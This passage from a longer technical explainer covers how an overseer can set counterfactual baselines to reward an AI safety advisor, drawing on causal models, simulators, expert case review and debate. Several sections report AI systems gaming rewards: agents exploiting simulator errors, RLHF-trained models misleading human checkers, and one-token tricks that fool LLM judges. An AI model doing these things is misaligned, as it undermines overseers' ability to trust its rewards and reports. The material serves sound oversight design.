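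Using only recent records reduces this error but leaves fewer cases. Rhee's registry held 129,033 patients, and the main analysis dropped about two thirds of them because a new guideline had standardised treatment in 2018. More uniform practice also reduces overlap, because overlap depends on exceptions to the usual practice.

The overseer could instead update the old baseline using sites that still have no advisor. If the accident rate on dangerous-looking days at those sites fell from 0.205 to 0.105, the overseer would lower the baseline at the other sites in proportion. This assumes that both groups of sites would have changed in the same way without the advisor. Rhee ruled out a similar comparison in the stroke data because the groups' trends hadn't been parallel beforehand. If the overseer gives the advisor to every site, there will also be no new records from sites without one.

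Records from before the advisor arrived have one advantage over records made by randomly withholding its warnings. If crews have come to depend on the advisor, they are in more danger on days when a warning is withheld, and under random withholding the advisor gets credit for averting that extra danger. The older records don't include it, so the advisor gains nothing from the crews' dependence. But it also isn't penalized for the extra accidents that dependence causes on days when it gives no warning, unless the overseer counts the harm on those days.

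## Causal models and simulators

The overseer can learn from past records how often similar days ended in an accident when nobody warned the crew. It uses a causal model to try to work out what would have happened on a particular day without a warning, and takes the result as the baseline b.

### Running the same day again

The usual tool is a *structural causal model*. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes it as a set of variables, each calculated by a fixed rule from its direct causes and a hidden noise term. All the chance in the model comes from the noise terms, so anyone who knew their values could calculate every other variable.

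Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed these models, set out three steps for answering a question about a single case:

1. Infer the hidden values from what happened.
2. Replace the warning with silence and leave everything else as it was.
3. Recompute the outcome.

Suppose gas collects in a pit on one of the sites, and the hourly reading follows the rule

next reading = current reading + 3 − 5V + U,

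where V is 1 if the crew ventilates the pit and 0 if it doesn't, and U stands for everything nobody measured. The reading was 20, the advisor warned, the crew ventilated, and the next reading was 19. U must therefore have been 1. Without the warning V would have been 0, and the reading would have been 20 + 3 + 1 = 24.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, use models of this kind to look back at how doctors treated intensive-care patients. Each result in their models fits only one value of the noise, so the replay gives a single answer, which they can feed into the next time step to replay a whole course of treatment. They assume no confounding, and they cite a proof that when several hidden quantities act together, two models can fit unlimited data perfectly and still give different replays. Their experiments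 avoid this problem by assuming that each quantity measured in a patient has its own noise term.

### Why perfect trial data can't identify the rescues

An accident either happens or doesn't, so it reveals much less about the hidden circumstances than a gas reading does. Suppose the overseer has perfect trial data for dangerous days, showing 40 accidents per 100 days without a warning and 10 per 100 with one. At least two different worlds would produce those figures:

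| Per 100 dangerous days | If warnings never cause accidents | If warnings cause as many as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Accident only without a warning | 30 | 40 |
| Accident either way | 10 | 0 |
| Accident only with a warning | 0 | 10 |
| No accident either way | 60 | 50 |

In the right-hand column, warnings prevent every accident that would have happened without them, but crews hurrying off the scaffold have 10 new accidents on other days.

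Let s be the share of days that would have an accident whether or not the advisor warns. The share that would have an accident only without a warning is then 0.40 − s. Accidents follow 10% of warnings, so s is between 0 and 0.10, and this second share is between 0.30 and 0.40. A warning averts the accident on these days, and 90% of all warned days end safely. The probability that a safe warned day was an averted accident is therefore between 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 and 0.40/0.90 = 0.44.

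Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive these limits in general. With p₀ and p₁ for the chances of an accident without and with a warning, they are

max(0, p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁) ≤ P(averted accident | warned and safe) ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)/(1 − p₁).

The range provably can't be narrowed without more information or another assumption. If warnings never cause accidents, the answer is exactly 0.33. The trial of kidney alerts is a reason to check that assumption, even though it sounds safe.

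Tian and Pearl note that courts often treat an exposure as the probable cause of an injury if it more than doubles the risk. The advisor's warnings raise the chance of a safe day from 0.60 to 0.90, a factor of only 1.5, and even the upper limit of 0.44 is below one half. So although this advisor prevents three quarters of the accidents on dangerous days, nobody could show from the trial that any particular safe day was more likely than not an averted accident.

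Ordinary records that may be confounded are much less informative than a trial. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) restates Tian and Pearl's limits for this case. The share of days on which a warning would prevent an accident lies between zero and the share that were either warned and safe or unwarned with an accident. If a supervisor had warned on 80% of dangerous days and the accident rates were as above, the upper limit would be 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80. For a particular safe day after a warning, the records alone are consistent with any probability from zero to one that the warning prevented an accident.

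Trial data and ordinary records together can sometimes settle a case that neither settles alone. Tian and Pearl invent a drug that 1,000 of 2,000 patients choose to take. Two of those who take it die, and so do 28 of those who don't. In a separate trial, 14 patients in every 1,000 die without the drug, so if none of the 2,000 had taken it, 28 would have died. The 28 deaths among patients who avoided the drug account for all of these, so the drug must have caused both deaths among its users. Tian and Pearl admit they contrived the numbers to make the point.

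*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that better measurements can also narrow the range. Suppose a wind gauge splits the 100 dangerous days into 40 on which a warning lowers the chance of an accident from 0.94 to 0.22, and 60 on which it lowers it from 0.04 to 0.02. The overall accident rates are still 0.40 without a warning and 0.10 with one, but the probability that the warning prevented an accident on a safe warned day now lies between 0.33 and 0.37.

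### Paying for the average or for each day

The overseer can reward the advisor correctly without knowing on which days a warning prevented an accident. In both columns of the table, warnings reduce accidents by 30 per 100 days, and a flat baseline of 0.40 gives that total.

The replay for each day might still be worth using, because it would make the credit vary much less from one warning to the next. Suppose the model assumes that warnings never cause accidents. A safe warned day gets a baseline of 0.33. A warned day with an accident gets a baseline of 1, because the accident would have happened without the warning too. Before the cost of the response, the advisor earns 0.33 on a safe day and nothing on a day with an accident, so its average credit is still 0.30. The variance of the credit falls from 0.09 to 0.01, so the advisor would need far fewer warnings to learn.

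But this baseline depends on the outcome, which the advisor can influence, so it breaks the independence condition. Suppose the advisor words its warnings so badly that crews ignore them, and the chance of an accident stays at 0.40. Under the replay, every accident counts as unavoidable and carries no penalty, while every safe day still earns a credit of 0.33. After the 0.05 deduction, the advisor averages 0.60 × 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.15 per warning, even though the warnings averted nothing. With the flat baseline, it would average −0.05.

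The overseer can prevent this by inferring the hidden circumstances only from evidence that existed before the warning, such as the wind and the state of the scaffold. It could also record whether the crew responded and include that in the model, so that a warning nobody acted on earns no credit.

### Counting the harm that warnings cause

Some overseers would care whether warnings cause accidents, even if the warnings prevent more accidents than they cause. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it.

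They define the *counterfactual harm* of an action as the average amount by which it leaves someone worse off than a default action would have, counting only the cases where it does. For a warning with silence as the default, this is the average of max(0, Y(1) − Y(0)), and the corresponding benefit is the average of max(0, Y(0) − Y(1)). Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives the averted harm, so an ordinary reward treats one accident caused as cancelling one prevented. An overseer who objects to that can use

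benefit − (1 + k) × counterfactual harm,

where k is how much extra weight it gives to harm the warning causes.

If warnings on dangerous days never cause accidents, this comes to 0.30 for any k. If they cause as many as the trial data allow, it is 0.40 − (1 + k) × 0.10, which is 0.20 at k = 1 and zero at k = 3. After subtracting the cost of a response, an overseer with k = 3 would want these warnings in the first case and silence in the second, but it couldn't determine which case it was in even from a perfect trial. Richens and colleagues note that an overseer without the full causal model can still calculate an upper limit on the harm.

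"Counterfactual Harm" applies its measure of harm to a published model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, comparing doses with no dose. A dose slightly lower than the most effective one reduced counterfactual harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how each patient's response varies with the dose, and the trials behind the model didn't observe the same patient with and without the drug.

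Richens and colleagues also prove that any reward based only on what happened can favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains afterwards. They prove only that such a change exists, not that it is likely. The theorem also applies only to people who care about the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. An overseer who only wants fewer accidents has no reason to change the ordinary reward.

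In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tried to limit this kind of harm before anyone uses a system. Their system helps people classify images by requiring them to choose from a short list of labels. It harms someone who would have been right without the list but gets the answer wrong because of it.

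Suppose a system gives people a list of possible labels for an image, and they must choose from it. Researchers can estimate the harm it causes from people working unaided if they assume that removing wrong labels never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The system then causes harm only when a person would be right alone and the list omits the right label. No experiment can test this assumption, because it compares two answers by the same person to the same image. A weaker assumption, that shorter lists containing the right label don't lower people's average accuracy, can be tested but gives only a wide range for the harm. For example, suppose people working alone get 77 of 100 images right, and the list omits the right label for 3 of those. If the list includes the right label for 20 of the other 23 images, the harm could be anywhere from 3 to 23 cases.

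In data from 145 people labelling noisy photographs, every system that shortened the list of labels caused some harm under the stronger assumption. When Straitouri and colleagues capped the acceptable harm at 1% of cases, the most accurate systems exceeded the cap. An overseer could make a similar check during a silent run by asking which of the unaided crews' safe decisions a warning would have overturned.

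### Heat alerts

Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an advisor inside a simulator to find out when the US National Weather Service should issue heat alerts to keep older people out of hospital.

The simulator takes its weather from real daily records, because no alert can change the weather. Each county has only 11 summers of suitable data, so during training they also used summers from other counties in the same climate zone. For hospital admissions, they fitted a statistical model to Medicare records from 761 counties between 2006 and 2016:

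expected admissions per person = λ(s) × [1 − A × τ(s)].

Here A is 1 on a day with an alert and 0 otherwise, and s describes the day, including the heat, the date and recent alerts. The counterfactual baseline λ(s) is the admission rate without an alert, and τ(s) is the share of those admissions that an alert prevents. If λ were 5 per 100,000 people and τ were 0.02, an alert would avert 0.1 admissions per 100,000. In the fitted model, τ falls after recent alerts, an effect known as alert fatigue.

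The reward falls as the predicted admissions rise, on days with and without alerts. Because the reward counts all the simulated harm, the overseer doesn't have to subtract a baseline. But the model keeps τ between 0 and 1, so an alert can never increase admissions, and the reward doesn't account for the burden of responding to alerts. Considine and colleagues therefore gave the advisor an alert budget equal to the number of alerts the Weather Service had issued in that county that summer.

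Considine and colleagues also had to decide which admissions to count. Earlier research had found more admissions for heat stroke and for fluid and electrolyte disorders when there was an alert, possibly because alerts made people recognise their symptoms and seek care. Counting those admissions would have penalised alerts for getting people treated, so they excluded them and counted conditions such as septicaemia, urinary tract infections and complications of diabetes. This avoided the reporting problem but left out the illnesses most obviously due to heat. An overseer whose crews report more minor injuries after a warning would likewise have to decide whether to count them.

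They tested the policies in 30 counties and compared each with the Weather Service's actual alerts:

| Policy | Median difference in simulated reward |
|---|---|
| Standard learning algorithms, four kinds | −0.123 to −0.063 |
| Alerts on randomly chosen days | −0.015 |
| Alerts on the hottest days, chosen with hindsight | 0.022 |
| Alerts above a local heat threshold until the budget runs out | 0.030 |
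| Best learning algorithm, allowed to alert only above a threshold | 0.042 |

The standard algorithms did worse than picking days at random, because they struggled to save alerts for later in the summer. Restricting them to very hot days, with a threshold chosen separately for each county, fixed this. The best algorithm then tended to issue alerts in shorter runs than the Weather Service did, which reduces fatigue. But a simple threshold rule achieved most of the same gain without reinforcement learning.

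Considine and colleagues estimate that the best policy would prevent about 222 admissions a year if it worked equally well across the country, with a 95% interval from 491 more admissions to 1,131 fewer. The central estimate is about 0.03% of the admissions they counted. When they trained on data from 2006–2013 and tested on data from 2014–2016, the median gain fell from 0.042 to 0.007 and was no longer statistically significant.

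All these gains come from the same hospital model that supplied the training reward. If the model overstates how much alerts help on certain days, a policy that favours those days will score well in both training and testing. Considine and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing a new set of plausible coefficients for each simulated summer, so the advisor couldn't rely on the errors of any one set. The advisor could still exploit an error that all the sets shared, such as the assumption that alerts never do harm.

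### Aircraft and driverless cars

Airliners carry systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Collisions are too rare for a trial, so engineers test these systems on simulated encounters. They generate pairs of flight paths from a statistical model of air traffic, simulate each pair with and without the system, and count the collisions. The *risk ratio* is the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it.

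The International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for these systems, in Annex 10 to its convention, sets upper limits on this ratio. If the other aircraft has no such system, at most 18 collisions may remain for every 100 that would have happened. The limit is 32 if the other aircraft has the system but doesn't respond, and 4 if it has the system and responds. Because engineers simulate the same encounter twice, with and without the system, they can also count the collisions that an advisory causes, which a trial on real flights could not do.

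These figures depend on how the simulated pilots respond. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although its collision-avoidance system had advised a climb. All 71 people on board died. An overseer that used simulated crews for both Y(0) and Y(1) could reward warnings that real crews ignore. The overseer should take Y(1) from what actually happened and simulate only Y(0), the outcome without the warning.

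When a safety driver takes over from a driverless car, companies testing these cars replay the situation in simulation to see whether the car would have hit something without the driver's intervention. In its first report to California's vehicle regulator, Google listed 341 takeovers in about 424,000 miles up to November 2015. In 272 of them, the car had detected a fault and handed over control. In the other 69, the driver had stepped in for safety, and according to the simulations, 13 of those would otherwise have ended in contact with another object. Crediting the drivers with preventing a collision at every safety takeover would therefore have overstated their effect about fivefold.

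Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, published a longer record in 2020, covering 6.1 million miles in Arizona. It lists 47 contacts, of which 18 happened and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened without the safety driver. Leaving out the simulated contacts would have made the software look much safer than it was.

A recording shows where everyone was when the driver took over, so the driver can't exaggerate that afterwards. But to replay the scene without the takeover, the company has to model what other road users would have done next. A cyclist might have braked or swerved, and a small change in that assumption could turn a near miss into a collision. Neither the company nor an advisor paid for averted harm should control the replay, because a company testing its own cars would like it to show few collisions, and the advisor would gain if it showed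 many.

### When the advisor finds the simulator's mistakes

A simulator's estimates are hardest to inflate if the overseer finishes the simulator before training the advisor and gives it only inputs that the advisor can't affect, such as the weather. Alarming reports then have no effect on b. But the advisor still chooses when to warn, and over thousands of warnings it can learn where the simulator overstates danger.

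Suppose the simulator gives a 0.10 chance of an accident on 90 of the 900 quiet days and zero on the other 810. It correctly predicts 9 accidents over the year, so an overseer who compared this total with the number of accidents in a year of unwarned quiet days would find no error. But a pointless warning on one of the 90 overrated days earns the advisor 0.10 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.04. Warning on all 90 earns it 3.6, while the responses impose a burden on the sites equal to 4.5 accidents.

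In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. In the least random version of the simulation, the agent exploited errors by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing properly. It scored about 2,086 there but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. When they made the simulation more random, the agent could no longer depend on these errors, so it scored 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

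The overseer could also use two simulators built by separate teams and take the lower baseline. If each simulator overstates the danger on an independently chosen tenth of the 900 quiet days, both will do so on only about 9. This helps much less if both teams used the same records, because the simulators will probably share mistakes. Taking the lower of two noisy estimates also under-rewards useful warnings.

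A better check is to withhold some of the warnings the advisor decides to send. At a withholding rate of 0.1, the overseer would get 9 unwarned days a year from the 90 days whose risk the simulator overrates. If the simulator's accident probability of 0.10 were correct, the chance of no accident on 29 such unwarned days would be about 5%. The overseer would therefore need just over three years of withholding without an accident on those days to be fairly confident that the simulator was wrong. Withholding those warnings would cause no extra accidents because they were pointless, but the overseer wouldn't know that in advance.

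A simulator that uses only the overseer's instruments doesn't close the information gap either. More detailed inputs could, but they would have to come from sensors the advisor doesn't control.

### Language models as simulators

Most hazards have no equivalent of a traffic model or hospital equation. For these, a language model can read a case file written in ordinary prose and describe what might have happened without the warning. The overseer can run it many times and count the accidents.

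Some evidence suggests that language models can make useful simulators. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), researchers trained agents on experience generated by a language model. On WebArena, a test of website tasks, these agents did more than 30% better than agents trained with the comparison methods. The researchers could check this result by running the agents outside the simulator, but an overseer can't rerun a day without the advisor's warning to check what a simulator predicts would have happened.

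Language models have had more trouble judging how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested them on short programs with a hidden value, which they had to infer from the program's output before working out what a different input would have produced. Models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were 25 to 40% less accurate on these problems than on ones where they only had to predict the effect of a change. Newer models may do better, but a case file about a scaffold leaves out far more than a short program does.

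The simulator also has to predict what people would have done. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave language models extensive data about individual Americans and asked them to answer as those people would. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. A baseline can still be accurate despite some errors about individuals if they cancel out. Too little variation could be worse, because many accidents happen when somebody does something unusual, and a simulated crew that always behaved typically might have too few accidents.

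The advisor could also influence a language model through the case file. Even if the overseer removes the advisor's report, a supervisor may have copied its alarming phrases into the site log. The overseer should therefore use only sensor readings and notes from before the warning. It should also build the advisor and the simulator on different language models, because a shared model might let the advisor predict which days the simulator would overrate without learning this from its rewards.

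## Expert review after the event

The overseer can also ask people who know the work to judge how likely an accident would have been if nobody had warned the crew. Each reviewer reads the case file and gives a probability, and the average becomes the baseline b. If three scaffold engineers say 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, b is 0.40.

For one-off events such as the first filling of a dam, expert review is almost the only evidence available. An engineer could build a simulator, but nobody could have checked it against a failure of that dam.

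On ordinary site-days, reviewers can use evidence that the other methods usually miss, because a crew that stops work to inspect may find a fault that existed before the warning, such as a cracked clamp. Suppose inspections find a fault on 80 of the 100 truly dangerous days and on none of the 100 harmless lookalikes. If reviewers weigh this evidence correctly, they put the chance of an accident at 0.40 when the inspection found a fault, and at (20 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.01)/120 = 0.075 when it didn't. A useful warning then earns 0.185 on average, and a warning on a lookalike earns 0.015. With the overseer's instruments alone, warnings on lookalikes earned more than useful warnings.

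So good reviewers could close most of the information gap. The best evidence on how good reviewers are comes from hospitals.

### Preventable deaths and patients who would have lived

For decades, researchers have asked doctors to read the records of patients who died and judge whether better care would have saved them. Reviewers of an AI advisor's warnings would more often judge whether a warning prevented an accident, but both groups have to work out an outcome that the records don't show.

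Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published an influential study of this kind in 2001, covering 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but rated only 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After allowing for disagreement between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health with optimal care.

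In a critique of the study, the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suggested that doctors who had heard alarming national figures about medical error might unconsciously want to show that things weren't so bad. But it also noted that the 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier large study, so the dispute was mainly about the later adjustments.

English studies found a similar gap. Hogan, Healey and colleagues (2012), in *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals*, had 17 recently retired doctors review 1,000 deaths. The doctors found that a problem in care had contributed to 131 of the deaths. They then judged on a six-point scale whether the death was preventable, and put the chance above 50% in only 52 cases. They thought most of those 52 patients had less than a year to live anyway.

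Similar-sounding questions would give an overseer very different baselines. If the chance of an accident without the warning was 0.40, a useful warning should get a reward of 0.25. When the overseer asks whether the danger was real, reviewers will say yes on every dangerous day, and counting each yes as a baseline of 1 raises the reward to 0.85. If it asks whether an accident was more likely than not, as the hospital studies do, the honest answer is no, and counting that as a baseline of 0 lowers the reward to -0.15. The overseer has to ask for the probability of an accident over a stated period. The period matters because a repair that prevents Monday's accident hasn't averted much if the scaffold would have collapsed on Thursday anyway.

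Reviewers' answers to even a careful question can change within a few years. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) added reviews of 2,400 deaths from 2012/13 to the original 1,000. Reviewers judged 3.0% of the new deaths avoidable, compared with 5.2% of the original ones. Care may have improved, but the patients also seemed sicker, the form had changed slightly, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues. If a baseline of 0.40 fell by the same proportion, a useful warning would earn about 0.08 instead of 0.25, even if the sites were as dangerous as before.

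### How much reviewers disagree

In both English studies, a second doctor reviewed some of the records. Agreement was measured by *kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.49 in the first study and 0.45 in the second. A later review of 23 studies, led by Manaseki-Holland, found kappas from 0.10 to 0.50 for judgments about the preventability of deaths.

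*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) examined the sources of this disagreement. Reviewers gave each death a percentage as well as a verbal rating. In 191 British cases, only 27% of the variation in the percentages came from real differences between cases. About 9% came from some reviewers being harsher than others, and the remaining 64% was inconsistency from one review to the next. The American figures, from the Hayward and Hofer deaths, were slightly worse.

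Averaging helps. If one review has reliability ρ, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If a single review has a reliability of ρ = 0.25, it takes 12 reviews of the same case to reach a reliability of 0.80, the standard Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a decision about a single death. Meeting that standard for an advisor that sends 100 warnings a year would take 1,200 reviews a year.

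Training an advisor probably doesn't need so many reviewers per case, because their errors also average out across warnings. Suppose reviewers' estimates for a dangerous day scatter around the correct 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With one reviewer per case, the variance of the reward rises from 0.09 to about 0.15. It is about 0.11 with three reviewers and 0.095 with 12. Most of the remaining variance comes from whether an accident happened, which more reviewers can't reduce.

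Comparing institutions requires many case reviews for each one. The UK government planned to rank English hospitals using 2,000 case reviews a year, about 14 for each of the 141 acute trusts. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, called the plan unsuitable for classifying performance. A review of 23 studies estimated that each hospital could need 200 to 300 case reviews. An overseer using case reviews to choose between two advisors would also need many for each.

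Disagreement among reviewers can also raise the baseline. In about 9% of individual reviews in the British data, the reviewer judged the death probably or definitely preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the noise from the ratings, fewer than 1% of deaths met that standard, because other reviewers would have disagreed with many of the high ratings.

Something similar happens on quiet site-days, because nobody can give a probability below zero to offset an estimate that is too high. If one reviewer in ten says 0.70 and the others say zero, the average baseline is 0.07, and the advisor earns 0.01 for a pointless warning. If the median of three independent reviews is used instead, the average baseline falls to about 0.02, and the advisor loses 0.04 for the same warning.

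Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found no evidence that these percentages do more than rank cases. A death rated at 40% may have been more preventable than one rated at 20%, but nobody has shown that better care would have saved 40 out of 100 such patients. They suggest asking how good the care was instead, but that wouldn't help the overseer, whose reward formula needs a real probability.

### When reviewers know how the day ended

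*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was likely all along. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) showed that people who read a report of how an event ended rated that ending as more likely, even when the report was false. They were largely unaware of this effect and overestimated what they would have known without the report.

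Attempts to replicate this experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication with 890 people and two failed ones. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, and warning people about it has little effect. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that their reviewers knew every patient had died and that this knowledge had probably inflated the share of deaths they judged preventable.

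For an advisor, the bias would usually work the other way and make b too low, because most days end safely after a heeded warning, and an accident then seems to have been unlikely. On the few days with an accident, the bias would make b too high.

Suppose reviewers answer 0.30 after a safe day and 0.70 after an accident, when the correct answer is 0.40 in both cases. A warning that crews heed then earns an average of 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.19, instead of 0.25. A warning that crews ignore earns an average of 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.01, instead of −0.05. The advisor has less reason to make its warnings effective, because the reviewers partly excuse each accident as inevitable. This extrapolates from Fischhoff's work, which asked people about the ending they had read, not one that a warning might have prevented.

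*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to participants and told them how each turned out. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated one of the experiments with 692 people, compared with 20 in the original.

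Professionals also judge decisions partly by their outcomes. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave anaesthetists case histories that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

After a warning and a safe day, outcome bias would make the warning look wise, and a reviewer who thinks well of the advisor may give it a generous baseline. Hindsight bias and outcome bias can therefore push b in opposite directions. Outcome bias could also lower b if reviewers see a wasted morning instead of a crew that went home unhurt. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the question reviewers are asked, so an overseer shouldn't count on the two biases to cancel. Asking for the chance of an accident invites hindsight bias, while asking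 whether the warning was a good one invites outcome bias.

### Hindsight simulation

Feedback for training AI can be better when the people giving it know the outcome. Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they rate highly. If people rate a shopping assistant before the parcel arrives, they reward it for making them expect a good purchase.

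In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting the rating later. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A separate language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television doesn't have the resolution they needed. The evaluator rates the conversation only after that. The simulation can leave out the chatbot's words, so that flattering descriptions can't improve the simulated result, which meets the independence condition. Liang and colleagues argue that the condition holds even if the chatbot's own model supplies the simulation, because the simulation's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

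Researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. A larger Llama model played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. When the small models were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their real results got worse. One chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did.

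Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people, who chose from a list of products with hidden features. Buyers learned afterwards whether the product met their requirements, and could keep or return it. The utility score was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated hindsight |
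|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of regretted decisions | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. That is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor reward. But the feedback used in training came from a language model, and the participants only chose from prewritten questions and read pregenerated answers.

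The method also helps less with warnings than we would expect from these numbers. A buyer eventually finds out whether the television has 8K resolution, but a crew that heeds a warning finds out only that nothing happened, so it still can't tell whether the warning was a false alarm. Similarly, people in the user study who decided not to buy received no further information, so they never learned whether they had avoided a bad purchase.

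If an overseer shows reviewers a simulation of the day without the warning, the baseline comes from the simulator, and the reviewers can only accept or correct it.

### Advisors that learn to convince

If reviewers read the advisor's reports, it can earn more reward by becoming more persuasive. Language models can learn to do this from ordinary training on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to check a model's answers. After training, the model convinced them more often but was not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

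A language model used in place of expert reviewers can also be fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models checking answers against a known solution often accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a single colon or a sentence promising to reason step by step. Training a judge on examples of these tricks made it much harder to fool, but an advisor in continual training could keep finding new ones.

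Checking a counterfactual is harder than either of these tasks. The researchers could use a program's tests to count how often people were wrong, but no such test can show that an engineer reviewing a site-day was too easily convinced.

The effect might also spread to other subjects. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the assistant trained on immediate ratings of shopping advice scored slightly worse than the untrained model on several tests of truthfulness and flattery unrelated to shopping. On avoiding made-up answers, for example, it scored 0.43 against the untrained model's 0.44, while the assistant trained with hindsight scored 0.50.

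### Keeping reviewers independent

The simplest protection is to hide the advisor's report from the reviewers, but they may then fall back on 0.205 for every day that looks dangerous. A compromise is to let the advisor point to evidence, such as a photograph or sensor reading, without giving its argument. The advisor could still choose misleading photographs, so someone else should collect the rest of the file.

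Reviewers shouldn't know whether there was an accident or whether the advisor warned. If they only receive files from days when the advisor warned, they will know it thought each day was dangerous, so the overseer needs to mix in files from days without a warning. Inspection findings can also depend on the outcome, because investigators search a collapsed scaffold more thoroughly than one that stayed up and are more likely to find a cracked clamp. The overseer should therefore order the same inspection for every reviewed day and give reviewers the findings without the outcome.

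Reviewers may still find information that was withheld from them. Hogan and colleagues didn't give their reviewers the hospitals' official death rates, but acknowledged in 2015 that the reviewers could easily have looked them up. An engineer reviewing a well-known accident could also look up details left out of the review materials.

Hindsight can't bias an estimate made before the outcome is known. The overseer could have an engineer write down a probability when the warning arrives, while the crew is still climbing down. Better still, the engineer could rate each dangerous-looking site in the morning, before the advisor has said anything. This would take 200 estimates a year instead of 100 and miss anything the crew finds later, but neither the outcome nor the advisor's wording could affect the estimates. Fischhoff's results suggest that asking reviewers afterwards to ignore what they know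 is a poor substitute.

**An opposing advocate.** If reviewers have to hear the advisor's case, a second AI system could argue that the day was safe and receive a larger reward the lower the reviewers set the baseline. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models defended different answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

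Those debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A case file can't establish what would have happened if the day had gone differently, so the gain from debate would probably be smaller. The opponent also needs access to everything the advisor saw, or the advisor could invent evidence that nobody can dispute. If the opponent argues so well that reviewers lower their estimate from 0.40 to below 0.15, useful warnings start to lose reward.

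Adding reviewers is the best-supported safeguard against random disagreement. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007) describe a statistical method for pooling several doctors' ratings, which helped overcome the uncertainty in classifying medical harm. The reviewers should work separately, because earlier hospital research found that discussing cases didn't improve reliability. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues also recommend assigning reviewers to cases more or less at random and not relying on a hospital's own staff.

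Adding reviewers doesn't reduce the errors they share. If an alarming report raises every estimate by 0.10, the average of 12 estimates is also 0.10 too high. Hindsight bias likewise remains in the average if all 12 reviewers know that the day ended safely.

### Testing reviewers on days with known outcomes

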